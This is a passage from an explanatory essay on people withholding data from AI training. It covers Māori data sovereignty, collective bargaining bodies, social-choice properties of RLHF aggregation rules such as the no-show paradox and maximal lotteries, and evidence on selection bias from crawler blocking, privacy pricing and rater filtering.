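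This refusal depended on decades of political work. In 1986 a tribunal that hears claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown, agreed that the Māori language was a *taonga*, or treasure. Mahelona (2022) explains in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* that the tribunal's recommendations are generally not binding, and that the government carried them out to varying degrees. Māori also claimed rights in the radio spectrum. Money from a claim over 4G frequencies paid for Te Hiku's speech recognition research, so the station could turn down the companies' money and still build the software.

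Te Hiku asks individuals for consent but sets collective rules for later use. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku's models use only material contributed with full consent, including around 1,000 hours of speech, and that contributors keep ownership. Users of the tools must accept a *kaitiakitanga* (stewardship) licence, which prohibits uses such as surveillance and discrimination. In the same article, a Māori commentator named Shedlock calls individual ownership of data a very Pākehā (New Zealand European) idea, because information about a family or tribe is "inherently collective".

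The software transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and outperforms similar attempts by large companies, according to *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024). Te Hiku's refusal therefore left those companies with a worse product, though it didn't stop them from working on the language. The station is now building Papa Reo, a platform on which smaller Indigenous communities can develop their own language tools while keeping control of their data (The IBR, *Teaching the machines to speak*).

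The dispute continues. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports on a workshop by the technologist Amber Craig, who argues that data should stay in Māori hands and that people should look after it rather than own it. Te Hiku's approach protects an archive well, but it offers less protection for Māori text already on the public web, which a crawler can collect without the station's permission.

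### Who could refuse for the members

Most groups don't have an archive or a treaty. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that these groups need trusted organisations to hold their data and negotiate for them. Information is usually either private or public, and the companies with the most money gain the most from public information. These organisations could instead release data on terms that cover payment, reporting and permitted uses. The terms on permitted uses matter most for people worried about a chatbot's values.

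| Institution | Source of its authority | What it can withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Its members | Future work, and any rights its members control | Companies may replace the work or buy it elsewhere |
| Data trust | People who place their data with trustees | A shared dataset | It has little power until many people have joined |
| Collecting society | Contracts with authors and publishers | Licences for their works | Copyright doesn't protect facts or opinions |
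| Indigenous authority | A people's own institutions, sometimes backed by a treaty | Archives and knowledge in its care | It can't recall what is already public |

A union would suit paid raters, who could refuse new work together. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that the NewsGuild, an American union for media workers, could help newsrooms and journalists license their work jointly. They also describe UbuntuAI, a proposal for African artists to build a shared dataset that companies would pay to use. A collecting society for writers could do for the nurse's essays what GEMA does for German music, but it couldn't cover her ratings or chats. A data trust seems the best fit for those, provided her chatbot company lets her withhold the originals.

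Competition law is a serious obstacle, since independent sellers who agree on terms can look like a cartel. Vincent, Prewitt and Li want regulators to declare joint bargaining over data legal. They concede in a footnote that collective action by labour could create cartel conditions unhealthy for markets. That risk seems unlikely for bloggers and raters but more likely for large publishers, which might use such an exemption to shut out small AI developers.

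### Members who want to take part

Suppose 100 hospice nurses share an archive of their discussions about difficult conversations. Sixty vote to keep it from AI companies, but the other 40 want chatbots to learn from it. The vote overrides the 40, who may also suffer most from the result. In *Data Strikes*, when half of the women withheld their film ratings, the remaining women lost about four times as much as men did. A chatbot trained without the archive might similarly be worse at answering the questions that hospice nurses ask.

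The usual reply is that individual consent also binds other people. If the 40 can release the archive, a company can use it to learn about the 60, much as Target learned to recognise pregnant customers from the few who had told it. Neither rule leaves everyone free to decide. This is a good answer to the assumption that individual choice affects only the person choosing, but it doesn't show that the majority should always win.

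How much the group may decide should depend on whose information is at stake. A discussion among five nurses reveals something about all five, so one of them shouldn't be able to release it alone. The same reasoning supports Māori control over knowledge that belongs to a family or tribe. A nurse's own essays and ratings may help a company guess what her colleagues think, but so may her answers to an opinion poll, and no professional group has a right to forbid her from answering one. The majority can therefore fairly close the shared archive, but the 40 should remain free to rate chatbot answers and publish their own views.

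## Choosing a way to combine preferences when people may leave

Suppose the 40 nurses who want to take part rate chatbot answers while the other 60 stay away. To turn those ratings into one standard for everybody, the company needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that combines many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, has shown that some of them give voters a reason not to vote.

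### The voting rule inside RLHF

Anyone who trains a reward model on many people's comparisons is using an aggregation rule, perhaps unknowingly. In standard RLHF, the rule is close to the Borda count, in which each voter ranks the options and an option earns one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count.

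This happens because, at the best fit, the reward model's predicted wins for each answer add up to that answer's actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so an answer with more actual wins must get a higher score.

The proof assumes that the company has unlimited comparisons, that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) shows that a limited number of comparisons is enough if every pair comes up equally often, and warns that the match may fail if some pairs come up more often than others.

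*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. A colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour. Red gets five points against green and two against blue, so it wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five people like blue best.

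If one of the two red supporters leaves, red loses two points and green loses one. Blue, the last choice of the person who left, then wins with 6 points to red's 5 and green's 1.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from all five people | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Best-fitting reward score | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0 |
| Points after one red supporter leaves | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Best-fitting reward score | 1.75 | 2.17 | 0 |

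The scores in the second row predict that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but 60% actually prefer blue. The reward model gets this pair wrong because it has to fit all three pairs with one score per colour.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a small lead into a large one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe an idealised case in which the finished model gives each answer a probability proportional to

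old probability × exp(β × score)

Here β sets how strongly training pushes toward high scores. If the three colours start out equally likely and β is 1, the model names red 51% of the time and blue 38%. If β is 10, it names red 95% of the time, but after the red supporter leaves, it names blue 98% of the time. One departure from a group of five can therefore reverse the model's behaviour almost completely. A single departure would rarely do that among thousands of people, but a group leaving could.

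A company can also change the voting rule without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues point out that many prominent projects first take a majority vote on each pair of answers and train the reward model only on the winners. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Blue wins two such votes, red one and green none, so blue now wins even if everybody stays. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training penalties that imitate different voting rules, so that developers can choose a rule deliberately.

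### When staying away pays

An aggregation rule has the participation property if nobody ever gets a worse result by taking part honestly than by staying away. Instant-runoff voting lacks this property, although many people regard it as an improvement on ordinary elections.

Suppose a company asks 18 nurses which principle a chatbot should follow when a dying patient asks about the future. Principle x is to tell the truth at once, y is to ask first how much the patient wants to know, and z is to leave the subject to the doctor.

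| Nurses | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | x | y | z |
| 5 | y | z | x |
| 7 | z | y | x |

In an instant runoff, the option with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice. Here y drops out with 5 votes, which all go to z, and z beats x 12 to 6. The six nurses who most want the chatbot to tell the truth get the principle they like least.

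If two of those six stay home, x has only 4 first-choice votes and drops out instead. Its votes go to y, which beats z by 9 to 7. The two nurses get their second choice instead of their last by staying away. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams, who discovered this defect, called it the no-show paradox.

The nurses could plan this only if they knew how the others would vote, and raters rarely know that. The paradox therefore matters more as a reason for complaint than as a strategy. All six people answered honestly, and two of them were worse off for answering. A company running a public consultation would find that hard to explain to them.

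### Moulin's theorem

In the nurses' vote, y is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Twelve of the 18 nurses prefer y to x, and 11 prefer y to z. The instant runoff does not elect y, so a natural fix is to require a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that this repair brings the paradox back. With at least four options and 25 voters, no rule can always choose a single option, elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and have the participation property. Brandt, Geist and Peters lowered the number of voters to 12 in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016). They also showed that 12 is the lowest possible number, by using a computer to find a rule that meets all three conditions for four options and up to 11 voters.

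Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, so a search with even seven voters would have required more than 400 billion logical variables. Brandt and colleagues first considered only rules that depend on the margins of the head-to-head votes, which made the problem small enough for a program that solves logic puzzles. They then used the program's answer to guess a short proof that covers all rules.

Part of the argument can be followed by hand with ten voters and four options. Two voters rank the options abdc from best to worst, two dcab, three bdca and three cabd. Suppose a rule with the participation property elects a or b. (If it elects c or d, the same argument works with a and d swapped and b and c swapped.) Two more voters with the ranking abcd now join. By the participation property, the rule must still elect a or b, because the new voters would have done better to stay away if the result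 had moved to c or d.

Suppose the result is a. Two of the bdca voters leave. They like a least, so they would gain from any change in the result, and it must therefore stay at a. Then someone with the ranking acdb joins. The result must still be a, because that is the newcomer's favourite. But c now beats a, b and d by 6 to 5 each among the 11 voters, so the rule should elect c and can't. If the result is b instead, the rule fails in the same way after a few more steps.

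Moulin showed that the maximin rule satisfies both demands when there are three options, as long as it breaks ties in a fixed order. The rule picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. It could help a consultation on three draft principles, but not the rating of chatbot answers, since there are always more than four possible answers and usually far more than 12 raters.

The theorem establishes that the paradox must occur for some sets of preferences, but it doesn't establish how often. If everybody broadly agrees, it may never happen.

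### Rules under which leaving never pays

The Borda count avoids the paradox because it isn't guaranteed to elect a Condorcet winner. A voter who joins gives the most points to her favourite, the next most to her second choice, and so on, so an option can overtake the current winner only if she prefers it. The same reasoning shows that every scoring rule, which gives fixed points for each place in a ranking and adds them up, has the participation property. This includes plurality voting, where only first choices count.

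The drawback is that a majority's favourite can lose, as blue did. The result also depends on which other options are on the list. Without green, blue would have beaten red by 3 to 2. All five people rank green directly below red, so including green gives red five extra points.

Chatbots produce such near-copies all the time by rewording the same answer. Suppose the red supporter has left and the company adds two more colours that everyone ranks just below red. Red now wins by 13 points to 12, even though it has one supporter left and its rival has three. Choosing which answers to show raters can therefore affect the result more than a person leaving does. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though somebody still has to decide which answers count as close.

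The Borda count also rewards lying. If two of the blue supporters pretend to like red least, red falls to 5 points, green rises to 4, and blue wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters in RLHF have the same incentive. The rule still encourages people to stay, because a blue supporter would gain nothing by leaving.

Another escape is to let chance decide some cases. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities, one for each option, that no other set of probabilities can beat on average. Let M(a,b) be the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

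sum over all a and b of p(a) × q(b) × M(a,b) ≥ 0

According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras first considered these lotteries in 1965, and researchers in several fields have since rediscovered them. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 100%. The five people in the colour example would get blue whether or not the red supporter left.

The lottery divides the probability among the options when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose four people rank red, blue, green; three rank blue, green, red; and two rank green, red, blue. Red beats blue by 3 votes, blue beats green by 5, and green beats red by 1. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so red gets 5/9, green 3/9 and blue 1/9.

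Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, proved that maximal lotteries have a form of the participation property, even for groups. Let p be the lottery when everybody votes and p′ the lottery when a group has left. Taken together, all the voters like p at least as much as p′, because p is maximal for them. The people who remain, taken together, like p′ at least as much as p, because p′ is maximal for them. The group that left must therefore, taken together, like p at least as much as p′. Brandl and colleagues also showed that, under one mild condition, only maximal lotteries combine this guarantee with always electing a Condorcet winner.

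The guarantee depends on how people compare lotteries, however. If one of the four red supporters leaves the circle of nine, the probabilities change as follows:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody votes | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| One red supporter has left | 50% | 25% | 25% |

If we draw one colour from each lottery, the leaver is equally likely (31%) to prefer either draw, so by this measure she gains nothing by leaving. But if red is worth 10 to her, blue 9 and green 0, leaving raises the average value she gets from 6.6 to 7.3. Brandt and colleagues proved that, with at least four options and 12 voters, no lottery rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can guarantee that every voter does at least as well by taking part as by leaving, however strongly they feel about each option.

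Developers can already train language models to approximate these lotteries. In Nash learning from human feedback, the model learns to write answers that people prefer to those of any rival model, without relying on a single score for each answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared a method of this kind with standard RLHF on copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons of colours. With the preferences from the five-person example, the RLHF model nearly always answered red, while the model trained with the new method nearly always answered blue. When majority preferences formed a cycle, the RLHF model answered green every time, although nothing in the data favoured green, and the other model gave each colour about a third of the time. The experiment used one prompt and three one-word answers, so it confirms the theory but provides little evidence about real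 conversations.

Randomness is harmless for colours. For the dying patient's question, it would mean that two families with the same problem could get different advice by chance. That seems acceptable when every possible answer is reasonable, since it lets minority views appear some of the time. It seems wrong for safety rules, because a model that refuses a dangerous request two times in three still complies the other time.

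### From elections to reward models

Voters in an election rank a short, fixed list of candidates. In RLHF, as Dai and Fleisig (2024) explain in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, the number of possible prompts and answers is unlimited, each rater sees only a few, and the reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated. These differences weaken the guarantees that social choice theory gives for voting rules.

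Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that if each answer has its own score, one more comparison in favour of A over B can only raise A and lower B relative to every other answer. They describe this as a kind of participation incentive, but the guarantee is only partial, because the extra comparison can also change the order of two answers the rater never saw.

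They also proved that two groups can each rank A above B on their own and yet produce a model that ranks B above A when the company pools their data. An example with invented numbers shows how this can bring back the no-show paradox. Hospice nurses and oncology nurses compare answers A and B with a third answer, C, and the company shows the two groups different pairs.

| Raters | Prefer A to C | Prefer B to C | Order of the scores |
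|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice nurses | 9 of 10 | 80 of 100 | A, B, C |
| Oncology nurses | 30 of 100 | 2 of 10 | C, A, B |
| Both groups | 39 of 110 | 82 of 110 | B, C, A |

If only the hospice nurses take part, A comes first. When the oncology nurses join, B comes first, which is the answer they like least. Each of their comparisons moved the model toward their preference on that pair, but the company asked them mostly about A, so their answers lowered A and barely affected B. If the company had shown both groups every pair equally often, the model would have ranked the answers by Borda count, and joining couldn't have hurt them. A company that wants people to take part should check who sees which pairs, which is much easier than inventing a new voting rule.

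Real reward models also calculate scores from features that many answers share, so changing one answer's score changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that training with the usual penalties can produce a model that ranks B above A even when every rater prefers A. The Borda count never does that, and a model of this form can't reproduce the Borda count in general. The Borda count's participation property therefore isn't guaranteed to hold for such models, and there seems to be no proof that any commercial reward model has it.

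Training a language model directly on comparisons can also lower the score of the answer a rater preferred. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, sometimes observed this when they trained six versions of Llama. They also proved, under mild assumptions, that giving a little weight to one more comparison never reduces the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. But both answers may become less likely, while a third that the rater never saw becomes more likely.

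A nurse deciding whether to leave can be fairly confident that her rating helps the answer she chose against the one she rejected, but not that it improves what the chatbot finally says, or that withdrawing it would make the chatbot's answers worse. Her ratings of answers about chemotherapy might also affect how the chatbot talks about a divorce, if the reward model has learned something from them about bluntness in general.

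The company can't be sure either, because a comparison shows which answer she prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the raters come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for poor students, so the chatbot mentions it less. This helps the majority slightly and harms poorer students a great deal, but the comparisons don't show that difference.

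Collecting more comparisons from each person would help. If everyone supplies one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split into two halves with opposite preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. The company must then keep a record of which comparisons came from the same person, which it would also need to honour a later withdrawal.

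### Whether people can leave without breaking the rule

A right to leave is formally compatible with combining preferences. Each of these rules gives a result for whoever remains, so a company can't argue that departures make its task impossible. The choice of rule determines whether a person who leaves can expect a better or worse result by her own standards.

A company that invites people to contribute has good reason to prefer a rule under which nobody gets a better result by leaving. Under other rules, some people will get a worse result by answering honestly, and the company can't warn them because nobody knows in advance who they are. For reward models, this favours something close to the Borda count, with comparisons distributed evenly. Where the majority's favourite matters more and some randomness is acceptable, it favours maximal lotteries. Instant runoffs look like a poor choice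 for public consultations.

The participation property, however, protects only people who take part, not those who leave on principle. The red supporter who objects to all AI training still gets blue. The company hasn't withdrawn any service from her, so this isn't the kind of reprisal that medical ethics forbids, and people who abstain in an election accept the same loss. But a company should tell people about this risk before they decide whether to leave.

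A rule can also have this property without being fair. Brandl and colleagues note that a rule that always gives the same result has it too. If a company collected ratings and ignored them all, nobody would be better or worse off for taking part.

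## Finding out who leaves

Any aggregation rule gives a result for whoever remains, but how far that result is from what everybody would have chosen depends on who left. When 20 dissenters refused to take part in the chemotherapy example, support for answer A rose from 70% to 87.5%. If 20 raters had left at random instead, about 14 of them would have preferred A, and support would have stayed at about 70%. In general,

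error = share who left × (average among those who stayed − average among those who left)

For the 20 dissenters, this error, called selection bias, is 0.2 × (87.5 − 0) = 17.5 percentage points. A company knows how many people left and can measure the opinions of those who stayed, but it usually can't ask those who left for theirs. Researchers have therefore looked for differences they can observe between the two groups, starting with websites.

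### News sites that refuse crawlers

Websites' robots.txt files are public, so anyone can count how many refuse a crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, 2025) collected these files from the million most visited websites and recorded which sites completely blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. They also examined 3,668 news outlets rated for political leaning and factual accuracy by Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organisation.

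| Group of sites | Share refusing GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Million most visited sites | 10.6% |
| Thousand most visited sites | 25.2% |
| All rated news outlets | 34.2% |
| Outlets with high factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Outlets with mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Outlets with low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral outlets | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 4.1% |
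| Sites with a politically balanced audience | 18.5% |
| Sites with a mostly Democratic audience | 7.3% |
| Sites with a mostly Republican audience | 7.0% |

The 4.1% depends on how Media Bias/Fact Check classifies an outlet's content. The last three rows, which cover about 15,200 sites, instead classify sites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared links to them on Twitter. By that measure, the two sides refuse AI crawlers about equally often, and sites in the middle refuse them about two and a half times as often as either side. The 4.1% therefore doesn't mean that conservative sites in general admit AI crawlers while liberal ones keep them out.

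Both measures show the most refusals in the political centre. This pattern was absent in September 2022, before GPTBot existed, when 2.6% of sites with balanced audiences and 3.0% of those with one-sided audiences refused Common Crawl's crawler.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared only the outlets at the two ends of the same ratings. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable outlets refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer that skipped every site refusing any AI crawler would lose 1,908 of the 3,299 reputable sites that were online, and 45 of the 672 misinformation sites. This would raise misinformation sites' share of the list from 17% to 31%.

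Robots.txt doesn't show every refusal. The researchers requested pages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers to see which servers turned them away. ClaudeBot was turned away by 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites. Of the 56 misinformation sites that turned away both crawlers, only one also refused them in robots.txt. Counting only the refusals in robots.txt makes misinformation sites look more open to crawlers than they are.

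*Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026), a conference presentation, reported a similar gap among 9,611 publishers. Of the outlets with high factual reporting, 47% restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of those with low factual reporting. The more factual outlets also distinguished more between uses. They were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse a company's training crawler than its search crawler, while the difference among the least factual outlets was 4 points.

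The gap between training and search narrowed after July 2024, when Cloudflare introduced a one-click tool that blocks AI crawlers as a group. The available tools therefore partly determine who leaves and which systems they leave, much as a platform's default setting produced most of the Czech refusals.

### From the web to the training set

Refusals change what a crawler may collect, but developers still filter and select the text before training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore also looked at FineWeb, a public training set of cleaned English text from Common Crawl. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from sites with one-sided audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%.

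They don't claim that refusals caused these changes. One-sided text rose 12% in relative terms, but in their other comparisons partisan text grew by 19% to 55%, depending on the groups and years, so the increase is more credible than its size.

Although more than a fifth of the educational text that Common Crawl collected before 2024 came from sites that now refuse its crawler, the share of FineWeb that a scoring model rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. Some sites refuse only certain developers. The Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, for example, admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but refuse others.

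A change in the available sources can also shrink before it reaches users. In *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (2026), Zhou, Proserpio and Goli followed 8,082 news sites over four years. They counted refusals of crawlers that index pages for AI search or fetch them for users, but not training crawlers. Highly factual outlets made up 54.5% of the sites but 85% to 97% of those refusing, depending on the AI service. The sources still open to ChatGPT and to Perplexity, an AI search service, became less factual and more right-leaning.

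The shift was milder among visitors that Perplexity sent to news sites. They went to slightly less factual sites than before, but still to more factual ones than visitors from ordinary search engines did. Perplexity evidently still favoured reliable sources among those that remained. A developer choosing training text could do the same, so the mix of sites that allow a crawler is a poor guide to the mix a model learns from.

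### Who gives up personal data cheaply

Organisations run most websites. The most detailed evidence on individuals comes from *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (Lin and Strulov-Shlain, 2023). Lin and Strulov-Shlain asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would want for sharing their profile, posts, likes, list of friends and survey answers with researchers and advertisers. The users had a financial reason to answer honestly.

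The researchers randomly varied the default and the range of prices offered. People asked for 14% to 22% less when sharing was the default than when they had to opt in. They asked for 37% to 53% less when the prices ran from $0 to $50 than when they ran from $50 to $100. But the lower range also raised the share of people with extremely high valuations, including those who refused to sell at any price, from 15.5% to 21.2%.

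People who asked for less money tended to be younger, poorer and less educated. The same traits predicted a stronger response to the default and the price range. A design that collects more data can therefore make the data less representative, but it can also do the opposite if nearly everybody ends up sharing. These invented numbers show both effects for 100 younger and 100 older people:

| Design | Younger people who share | Older people who share | Younger people's share of the data |
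|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Opt-out | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Opt-out with a higher payment | 95 | 85 | 53% |

Lin and Strulov-Shlain used their results to compare the design that collects the most data with the one that gives the most representative sample. Switching to the second reduced the bias by 46.5% on average and the amount of data by only 7.7%. That looks like a worthwhile trade-off for a company that wants to know what its users think.

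Few people may leave when the toggle is already on, as in Claude's 2025 pop-up. If 5% leave, and their average opinion differs from that of the people who stay by 30 percentage points, losing them shifts the overall average by only 1.5 points. This is awkward for anyone who cares about consent, because the default that best preserves the mix of opinions can also be the one that reveals least about who agreed. People who opt in have made a clearer choice, but they may be a small and unusual group.

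The experiment measured the price of Facebook data and found differences in traits such as age and income. Younger and poorer people may want different things from a chatbot, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Photographers who stopped uploading

People can also leave after discovering that a company has released their work for training. In August 2020 the photo site Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 nature pictures that anyone could use to train commercial AI. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with those whose pictures were not.

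The affected photographers left the site at a higher rate, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40%. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, and people with several pictures in the dataset reacted almost twice as strongly as people with one. The effect grew about two years later, when generative AI became widely known.

Unsplash chose pictures that its editors had already selected for quality, so the affected photographers may have differed from the others from the start. But for a subsample of photographers, the researchers found no matching change on Instagram, so it's unlikely that the photographers were just losing interest in photography.

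Affected photographers' new uploads were also about 30% less novel compared with what the site already had, mainly because the mix of people uploading had changed. Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the whole catalogue for commercial AI would have halved the supply of new pictures.

Hirschman was concerned that the people who care most about quality may leave first. If experienced hospice nurses stopped writing about difficult conversations, later models would have to learn about them from people with less experience. The nurses' old essays would remain in existing collections, so the loss would mostly affect what models learn about new treatments and changing attitudes.

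### How knowing about training changes the answers

People who stay may also answer differently once they know that a model will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this in five experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

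Participants who believed they were training an AI to make proposals rejected more unfair offers than the others did, even when only other people would ever face that AI. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the researchers removed a webcam icon from the screen to check whether participants were merely reacting to being watched, and the effect remained. When the participants came back two or three days later, they played as they had before, although the researchers told them they were no longer training anything.

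An earlier paper by the same team, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), gives an idea of the stakes. In its first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6. Participants who were training an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than those who were not, but the two groups treated larger offers alike. Participants received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. The experiment therefore shows only that people would give up very small amounts of money for a fairer AI.

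In *Opting In?* (2026), the same researchers added a consent procedure. Some participants could choose whether to let an AI learn from their answers, and some could read how it would use them. Most agreed to the training, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, long and short explanations led to similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

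Because participants in the first experiment chose whether to read, the readers may have cared more about fairness from the start. The result also seems to conflict with the 2024 studies, in which just telling people about the training changed their choices. The earlier experiments may have had this effect because they repeated the words "Offer used to train AI" during the game, which made them hard to ignore.

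Suppose the hospice nurse usually gives a thumbs-up to whichever answer saves her time. If she learns that her ratings help set a standard for millions of families, she may start to favor slower but more honest answers. Her earlier ratings accurately reflect what she wants from a tool, and her later ones what she thinks the tool should do for everybody. The later ratings seem more relevant to setting shared values, so better-informed consent could improve the data as well as protect the people who supply it. But if only a few people read the notice, the company will mix the two kinds of judgment without knowing which is which.

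### Raters whom the developer removes

A developer may also discard the judgments of people who never asked to leave. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examines how consistently raters judge similar material. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

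The researchers then looked at PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Removing the less consistent raters therefore makes the group's standard stricter. A model trained on the filtered ratings might refuse more requests, including the nurse's question about morphine, although Ghafouri and colleagues leave open how filtering affects reward models. The scale may also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, because someone who gives every alarming prompt the maximum score of 100 will look perfectly consistent.

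This is exclusion, because the developer decides and the raters may never find out. The raters didn't object to the training, so we can't use their scores to infer the views of people who do. A developer may also have good grounds to ignore random clicks, whereas people who refuse to take part may have very firm opinions. The result is still useful here because it shows that changing whose ratings are counted can reverse many majority verdicts.

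Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics and ideology explained little of the inconsistency, so this filter doesn't seem to remove one social group in particular. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier research in which rules for cleaning web text disproportionately removed writing by and about minorities. A company that reports only how many people opted out would miss both kinds of exclusion.

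### Why deletion can hurt small groups more

The same number of deletions can matter far more in a small group than in a large one. Suppose a company has ratings from 9,800 hospital nurses and 200 hospice nurses and wants to estimate what share of each group prefers answer A. If both groups are evenly split, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is about 0.5 percentage points for the hospital nurses and 3.5 points for the hospice nurses.

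Now 100 people in each group have their ratings deleted. The error hardly changes for the hospital nurses but rises to 5 points for the hospice nurses, whose share of all ratings also falls from 2% to 1%. This happens even if the people who left had the same opinions as those who stayed. If their opinions differed, selection bias adds to the error.

The simulated strike by female film raters had a similar result, hurting the remaining women more than the men. Withholding data may harm a reward model less where groups agree, because the model can learn what hospice nurses prefer from hospital nurses who prefer the same thing. Groups that are both small and unusual face the greatest risk. Other people's data predict their preferences poorly, so they gain the most privacy by withholding their own, but nobody else's data can replace it.

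### From changed data to changed values

The research on websites and photographers shows that those who leave differ from those who stay, and that their leaving changes the supply of data. The claim that this changes a model's values is mostly an inference, because none of these studies compared a model trained on everyone's data with one trained only on the data of those who stayed.

The inference is plausible, since the models trained on survey answers reflected the mix of opinions in their training data. But Liu, Xu and colleagues set that mix themselves and trained directly on opinions. A newspaper's refusal removes only a tiny part of a pretraining set, and later training may hide the difference. Fan and colleagues trained models with and without the sites that had refused, but they tested the models' knowledge rather than their values.

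A study could make the connection by recruiting 1,000 raters who agree to let researchers use their judgments. They would all compare the same answers to moral questions. The researchers would then give them a real choice about whether a company may also train its chatbot on those judgments. If 200 refuse, the researchers would train three versions of a small model:

| Version | Ratings used |
|---|---|
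| Everyone | All 1,000 raters |
| Stayers | The 800 who agreed |
| Random removal | 800 chosen at random from the 1,000 |

The second and third versions have the same number of raters, so a systematic difference between them would come from who left rather than from how much data the researchers removed. If training runs vary by one percentage point, as in the earlier calculation for a single nurse, researchers would need about 13 models of each version to detect a one-point difference. They could afford to train that many if the models were small.

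The same design would work for websites. Researchers could repeat Fan and colleagues' comparison, add a version with an equal amount of randomly chosen news text removed, and ask all the models moral and political questions. They should ask before and after post-training, to see whether post-training removes any difference in the models' answers.

The study of raters would miss the most determined refusers, who wouldn't join any research on AI, but it could still measure how much of the selection bias reaches the model. If the 200 refusers differ from the others by 15 points on some question, their departure moves the average in the data by 3 points. A smaller shift in the model's answers would mean that training had reduced the bias, and a larger one that training had exaggerated it, as it exaggerated the majority's views in the survey experiments.

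## Correcting the result for people who left

When too few young people answer a poll, pollsters give slightly more weight to the answers of those who did. An AI company can correct its ratings the same way after some people withdraw theirs. Whether the correction works depends on why they left, as an invented population of 1,000 nurses illustrates.

### Weighting groups back to size

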